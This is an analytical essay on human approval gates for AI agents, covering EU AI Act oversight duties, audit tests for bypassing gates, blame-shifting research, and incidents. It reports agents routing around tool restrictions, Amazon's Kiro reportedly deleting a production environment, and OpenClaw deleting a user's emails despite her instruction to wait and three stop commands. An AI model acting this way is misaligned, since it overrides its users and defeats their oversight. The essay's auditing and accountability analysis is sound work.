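Legislators often respond to risky automation by requiring a person to oversee it. In 2022 the legal and policy scholar Ben Green compared 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people work with such systems. He concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require. They tend to defer to the algorithm, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. Green argued that the policies can also do harm, because having a person involved makes a faulty system seem acceptable.

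Green would shift the burden of proof to the institution that wants to use the algorithm. Before deployment, an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its staff can carry out the proposed oversight. GAO made a similar demand of the TSA.

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, also found that researchers often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule the system. Technical researchers measure errors and bias, but governance researchers seldom measure the oversight itself.

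Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more specific than many of these proposals. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organizations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

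These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues mean by causal power and epistemic access. They do less to ensure attention, since people who know about automation bias can still have it. Article 14 also sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider could supply a stop button, a clear display and a training course without finding out whether overseers catch anything. Gaube and colleagues recommend another layer of oversight in which developers and others study results over days or weeks and change the system when they find a problem. People at that level could notice that reviewers had approved all of last month's harmful actions, which no single reviewer would see.

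The Act's original text applied the high-risk duties from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to delay them until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. "High-risk" mainly refers to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, so Article 14 doesn't cover most coding agents' approval prompts, but it would cover an agent that rejects job applicants.

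### Following one action through the gate

Jarmak describes how to inspect an approval step without relying on the policy document. The inspector picks one type of action and follows it from the proposal to the lasting change. The inspector should run the test in an isolated copy of the system, because disabling a safeguard on a live system may cause the accident the safeguard was meant to prevent.

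To test a prompt that is supposed to stop an agent from deleting folders outside its project, an inspector first writes down the action, who decides, and what result would prove the control ineffective. The inspector then runs a harmless trial deletion and records the command the agent proposed, the text the reviewer saw, the reviewer's answer, the command the computer received, and the state of the folder afterward. If the text the reviewer saw differs from the command that ran, the reviewer approved something other than what ran.

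The inspector then causes the failures that the prompt should withstand:

| Test | Result if the gate works | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the deletion | The folder remains | The answer is only a record |
| Approve, then alter the command | The system asks again | One approval can cover an action nobody saw |
| Reuse an old approval | The system rejects it | Approvals outlast the situation they applied to |
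| Let the request time out | The folder remains | Silence counts as consent |
| Remove a program or service the gate needs | The folder remains | The gate fails open |
| Delete the folder with a different tool | The system blocks it or asks | The agent can go around the gate |

The last test is easy to neglect, but a refusal has to block every path to the result. In the reports of damaged files, many agents got around a restriction on one tool by using another. Inspectors should also run the tests with the reviewer's ordinary account, because an administrator may be able to stop an action that the reviewer can't.

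Finally, the inspector asks the reviewer what risk they think they are checking for and compares the answer with what the gate does. A reviewer may believe that a separate scanner has already looked for malicious code when no such scanner exists.

Jarmak tried this on a personal system and found that it failed. The system had a queue to hold decisions that an agent was not allowed to make, and it looked cautious on paper. But some scripts let actions through when a required component was missing, and commands could run without the validation the queue was supposed to enforce. The system could report that an approval step existed even as an action bypassed the person. In another of Jarmak's systems, a check was supposed to block code changes until someone had reproduced the bug, but it stopped enforcing that rule when a program it needed was absent.

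Two cases from one developer can't establish how often approval gates fail. They do show that a gate can fail even when its builder intends it to work, since Jarmak built the queue specifically to keep certain decisions in human hands. Ordinary use might never have revealed the fault, because the gate would have worked whenever all its components were present. Jarmak also acknowledges that the evidence for this kind of audit is thin. It consists of the four conditions from Sterz and colleagues and Green's review of government policies, not trials showing that audited gates prevent more harm.

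### Why code review may do better

Jarmak doesn't extend Green's pessimism to code review, because a code reviewer can run tests. If an agent says its new code stops retrying after five failures, the reviewer can run a test that simulates six failures. An official reviewing a decision about welfare benefits has no comparable test.

The advantage disappears when tests are poor or the change is very large. A passing test checks only the behavior it covers, and if the agent wrote both the test and the code, both may contain the same mistake. A reviewer facing thousands of changed lines and few tests has to work out the effects by hand, while approval still takes one click. With many agent approval prompts, the programmer has to do the same even for short commands such as `npm run analyze`, because the prompts supply no test to run.

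An inspector can ask what the reviewer can check and how long checking takes. For a database change, a useful prompt might show the result of a test run on a copy of the data, including whether the change could be undone. If reviewers have only the agent's explanation, they can judge whether it sounds plausible but not whether it is true.

### Traces of attention

A gate can pass all these tests and still protect nobody, because they establish only that a refusal would stop the action, not that the reviewer read the request. Records can usually show only that a reviewer didn't read it. Someone who approves a 60-line script in one second can't have read it, but someone who takes four minutes may have studied it closely or stepped away from the desk.

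Corrections are better evidence of review than approval rates. Jarmak imagines a reviewer who approves every database query an agent proposes, but only after fixing its date range or the customer it applies to. A log of only the final answers would show a 100 percent approval rate and make the reviewer look like a rubber stamp, even though each query would have been wrong without the correction. A company that stores the original request alongside the edited one can prove that somebody was reading. But most harmless commands need no correction, so a reviewer who makes no edits may still be reading them.

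Companies could also record whether reviewers open the relevant files or run the tests, or could require a written reason for each approval. These measures become less informative once reviewers know about them. People can open a file without reading it, and Jarmak warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a required box. Automated scores don't solve the problem either. One of Jarmak's own systems recorded that a proposed change scored 950 out of 1,000 on its sixth review by a model, above the threshold of 850. It didn't record how closely a person then looked at the change, or how many defects got through.

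An inspector who wants to know whether reviewers are paying attention has to plant a threat and see whether they refuse it.

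## Who is blamed after an approved action goes wrong

When an agent wipes a database after a programmer clicked "yes", the programmer's name appears in the log, but the names of the people who designed the agent do not. Some critics think the main effect of approval prompts is to shift blame to the user, because a product failure counts as the user's decision once they click. To support this claim, the critics would have to show that vendors gain from prompts that stop little harm, and that users take the blame for things they couldn't control.

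### Why visible protection wins votes

Governments may buy too much visible security even if nobody is fooled by it. *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) explains this with a model of voters, a government and a terrorist organization.

Voters can see counterterrorism measures against a particular kind of attack, such as guards at an airport, but not general measures such as intelligence work, which help against every kind of attack. The government also has different priorities from the voters and might prefer to spend some of the counterterrorism money on something else. Since voters can reward only what they see, a government that wants to be reelected spends more on visible measures than would be best for the public. Terrorists then switch to a kind of attack that those measures don't cover.

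A simplified example shows why sensible voters might still demand guards. Suppose terrorists can attack an airport or a train station, and will succeed unless the government spends money to stop them. The government has four units of money to spend. Spending one unit on guards lowers the chance of a successful attack by 10 percentage points at one site, while spending it on intelligence lowers the chance by 10 points at both. The terrorists attack whichever site is less protected.

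| Spending | Airport | Station | Chance of success at the weaker site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Four units of airport guards | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Two units of guards at each site | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Four units of intelligence | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Intelligence is the best choice, but voters can't tell whether the government has paid for it. If they don't insist on guards, the government may spend the money on something else and leave them unprotected. They therefore do better by demanding guards at both sites, although this leaves them less safe than they could be. With four possible targets, an attack would have a 90 percent chance of success if each target had one unit of guards, and a 60 percent chance if the same money were spent on intelligence.

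The voters in this example know how little the guards achieve, so the guards are a poor use of money rather than theater.

### Whether vendors have the same incentive

Customers can see every approval prompt but can't easily judge how well a sandbox or a classifier works. A cautious company choosing between two agents may therefore ask for prompts, which vendors can supply cheaply.

But a programmer notices the time each prompt takes, whereas a taxpayer hardly notices the price of an airport guard. Anthropic also did roughly the opposite of what the model predicts when it replaced most prompts with a classifier that users don't see. By publishing the classifier's detection rate, it gave customers a way to reward protection they can't see. Its decision to change the default later for enterprise customers than for others could mean that companies want visible human control, or could be ordinary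 caution about altering a business's settings.

Avoiding blame is another possible motive. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), the political scientist Kent Weaver argued that officials often care more about avoiding blame than about earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) describes how officials can avoid blame by influencing the public account of a failure, handing the decision to someone else, or adopting procedures that expose them to little blame.

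An approval prompt hands a decision to the user, so it could shift blame to the user too. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) cites research in which people delegated choices to others to escape accountability, and a programmer may also let an agent decide for a similar reason.

A motive to avoid blame doesn't prove that a vendor acted on it. Better evidence would be an internal test showing that users miss most dangerous commands, followed by a decision to keep the prompts and advertise them as human control. Researchers could also compare where different products use prompts. If vendors add them mainly where customers must document oversight, rather than where mistakes are most harmful, avoiding blame or meeting compliance requirements is a likely reason.

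Contracts could also provide evidence for the charge of theater, but only if they treat approved actions differently. Software vendors commonly limit their liability whether or not a product has approval prompts. A clause that makes customers responsible for everything their agent does shifts losses to them with or without a prompt. The charge would be stronger if a vendor accepted liability for unapproved actions but refused it for approved ones. Even then, the contract would generally settle only whether the vendor or the customer pays. It wouldn't bind a third party whose data the agent had leaked.

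### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can take most of the moral and legal responsibility for a failure despite having had little control over it. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, which Elish says can happen by accident or by design.

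One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of an important water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

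The operators made the accident worse, but other people had designed the control room, and the plant's managers had kept the reactor running even though they knew about the clogging filters that started the trouble. An approval prompt that shows only `npm run analyze` has a similar fault to that control room, because the user has to decide without seeing the most important fact.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat. They also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Only Uber could have changed these conditions, which made drivers stop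 watching the road.

Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, apply Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone to people who use agents. In their example, an agent books a trip on its own and chooses an unsafe airline or a hotel in a dangerous area. The developer can say that the agent acted independently at the user's request, and the user may be blamed despite having little insight into the choice. Nobody approved the individual bookings, so users can become crumple zones even without approval prompts. A prompt may make users easier to blame, but removing it wouldn't necessarily protect them.

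In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw on studies of industrial disasters to argue that many current AI safety methods leave operators and users to notice risks that designers should have removed. They call this "laundering responsibility for safety". They prefer to design the hazard out of the system where possible. For a coding agent, this might mean keeping customer data off the machine it uses, so that no approved action can leak it.

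### How responsible overseers feel

*Don't blame me* tested how an overseer's choices affect their sense of responsibility. The 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. When each video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system had grayed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

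Participants with one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also made better decisions, because the AI system always left the correct action available in the earlier videos. Feelings of responsibility and accuracy did not differ significantly among participants with two, four or six actions.

People felt about as responsible with two options as with six. The researchers see a risk that designers will offer "pseudo-choices" to keep overseers feeling responsible without giving them real control. Rejecting every action was one such choice, since it couldn't save the drone, and participants chose it in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Refusing to let an agent delete files is usually more useful, because it saves them.

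Participants with several options felt more responsible for the final crash than those with one, although nobody could have prevented it. Their answers may partly reflect crashes in earlier videos, which they could have prevented. The participants were also novices with nothing at stake. According to the paper's abstract, participants held the AI system equally responsible in every group, but the results include a significant difference.

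### How observers assign blame

Other experiments measure how outsiders judge the person and the AI system. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told about 160 people a story in which an AI system hacked bank accounts to make money. They varied who chose the goal (making money) and who chose the method (hacking). Each participant read one version and rated how much each party was to blame, from 0 to 100.

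| Version of the story | Average blame for the user | Average blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the method | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal, the AI chose the method | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Coding agents usually resemble the second version, since the programmer sets a goal and the agent decides how to reach it. An approval prompt could push observers toward the first version, because the programmer has agreed to the method as well. Carro and Lagnado didn't test this, but they could by adding a version in which the user approves the hacking. The extra blame would be fair if the prompt plainly described a bank robbery, but much less fair if it showed only the name of a script.

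Two of their other results suggest that blame depends on how people tell the story. When the human and the AI swapped roles, participants judged the human more of a cause, even for the same action. When the story included the developer, participants saw the developer as an important cause and the user as less of one. An incident report that mentions only the programmer and the agent may therefore make the programmer look more responsible than one that also names who designed the prompt.

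The wider evidence is mixed and doesn't support a rule that the human always takes the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* found that people held a person more responsible for a bad outcome when that person's teammate was an AI system rather than another human. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) argues that people blame drivers who could not reasonably have taken over in time. But Carro and Lagnado cite studies of autonomous vehicles in which people blamed the human less than the system, and a healthcare study in which they blamed the two about equally.

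Research on mock jurors comes closer to a real dispute because participants have to decide for or against someone. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), a radiologist and an AI system both missed a patient's brain bleed. Half of the participants sided with the patient, but the share fell to a third when the researchers told them how often the AI system wrongly cleared a scan. Similar evidence might help a programmer, since jurors who learned that Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands might find it harder to call the programmer's miss careless.

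In a related study that Penn State announced in March 2026, the AI system correctly flagged the scan but the radiologist still missed the bleed. Mock jurors were almost 50 percent more likely to side against a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI's flag, than against one who had read it twice. The extra reading reduced the blame even though the patient suffered the same injury in both cases. A company could adopt a two-step review for the same legal benefit without ever finding out whether it catches more errors.

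### The Kiro outage

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused an outage at AWS, the company's cloud business. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes in mid-December, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a system for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

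Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

Amazon and the newspaper's unnamed sources agree that the outage happened. Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved but calls this a coincidence, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The unnamed sources are the ones who say that Kiro chose to delete the environment and that the outage lasted 13 hours. The two sides also disagree about a second incident, which Amazon says happened elsewhere in the company and didn't affect AWS.

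The dispute is relevant to approval prompts because Amazon mentioned them in its defense of Kiro. It said Kiro by default "requests authorization before taking any action", but the employee had "broader permissions than expected". No one has reported publicly whether a prompt appeared before the deletion or whether anyone approved it. Amazon could therefore cite the prompts as evidence that Kiro was designed carefully, even though nobody has shown that a prompt played any part in the incident.

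Amazon had a commercial reason to blame the user, since it sells Kiro to other companies, but its explanation may be correct. If the employee's role had lacked permission to delete the environment, neither Kiro nor a person using that role could have deleted it. Amazon is also right that misconfigured access can cause damage with any tool. But a person with the same access might not have chosen to delete the environment.

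"User error" also doesn't explain who created the faulty permissions or why nothing else stopped the deletion. Amazon responded with new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, that the company had the power to introduce and a single employee did not. After later outages on its shopping site, Amazon came closer to acknowledging its own role. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that in that case its systems had let a user's error have "broader impact than it should have".

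### An instruction the agent lost

A user can also ask for an approval step and not get one. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting emails anyway. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and described her screenshot of the conversation. She told the agent to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 p.m., but it kept running commands. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended the agent's processes.

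Yue said the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its record of the conversation, and she believes her instruction was lost in the process. The screenshot supports her account of the deletions and the ignored messages. Her explanation of the cause is plausible, but no independent investigation has confirmed it.

Yue's instruction looked like an approval requirement, but only the model's memory enforced it. Jarmak argues that an agent's memory should not count as a gate, because a remembered instruction cannot independently stop an action. A harness could have held each delete command until Yue approved it, even if the model had forgotten her instruction.

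Yue had told the agent to ask first and tried three times to stop it. She could reasonably have expected at least one of those instructions to work, which weakens the case for blaming her for trusting it with her real inbox after a small test. She wrote that the experience had humbled her.

### What an approval record is good for

Recording who approved an action has legitimate uses. A bank needs to know which employee released a payment, and a software team needs to know who allowed a change to a live system. Without a record, a dishonest employee could blame the agent, and an honest one might be unable to prove that someone else gave permission. If a customer sees the correct price of a flight, buys the ticket and then changes their mind, the agent's developer shouldn't have to pay just because the agent filled in the form.

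An approval can also assign responsibility without hiding who did the work. When Jarmak adopts another programmer's code, the record credits the original author, but the maintainer who submits it is responsible for adding it to the project. A company could treat an agent's code the same way. Another of Jarmak's systems runs each request under the identity of the person who made it, so the log shows who made the request and the agent can't use permissions that person lacks.

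Responsibility may also make people more careful. Jarmak cites five experiments in which people checked an AI system's output more thoroughly when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. A programmer who knows that their name will appear beside a deletion may read the command again. This is a serious argument against removing individual responsibility, especially when the user has information that no classifier has. The argument holds only if the user can check the action, and even a careful user can't check a script whose contents are hidden.

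Human review sometimes stops serious harm. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 report on unsanctioned agent behavior during cyber testing describes a reviewer who refused a harmful change.

A good record can also protect the user. If it includes the exact text on the screen, a programmer can prove that the prompt never mentioned an outside address. Vendors and employers who say they want accountability should be willing to store what the reviewer saw, even when the record makes their design look bad.

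The evidence shows that prompts can move blame to users, but not that this is their main purpose or effect. Amazon cited Kiro's prompts in its own defense, but no experiment described here compared the same accident with and without an approval. The mock jury studies also suggest that people assign less blame when they learn how unreliable a system is or how carefully someone worked.

### Dividing responsibility for one command

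*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert et al., 2023) argues that people's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control an outcome. Jarmak turns this into a practical check. A company should find out which actions each person it holds accountable can authorize, change, stop or reverse. Timing also matters, because a rollback button is little help once the agent has sent the data to a stranger.

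The same framework tests whether a system behaves as the people affected by it reasonably expect, and whether its actions can be traced to someone who understood them and had the power to intervene. An agent can pass one test and fail the other. Yue knew exactly what she wanted, but OpenClaw didn't do it. At another company, an agent might do what everyone expects while using a shared account that hides who authorized the work.

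Suppose an employee's coding agent asks to run `npm run analyze`, and the prompt shows only that command. The employee clicks "yes". An attacker has altered the script so that it sends customer records to an outside server.

| Party | What they controlled | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The contents of the script | The theft |
| Employee | Whether to run the command or inspect the script first | Ignoring a warning sign they had the time and skill to check |
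| Employer | The agent's access to customer records and the network, and the employee's deadlines | Letting the agent reach both the records and an outside server |
| Vendor | The text of the prompt and the default protections | Asking for a decision without showing where the data would go |

More than one party can be responsible, and each party's share depends on the facts. The employee would bear much more responsibility if the prompt had said that the script would send customer records to an unknown server, or if the employee had turned off a sandbox that company policy required. If the vendor had supplied a sandbox that blocked outside connections and the employer had disabled it for everyone, the employer would bear more of the responsibility.

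The employer can test whether its policy is fair before a leak happens. It can give the employee the same prompt in a safe copy of the project, with their ordinary account and a normal deadline, and ask where the script will send data. If the employee has no practical way to find out, the company shouldn't hold them responsible for where the data goes.
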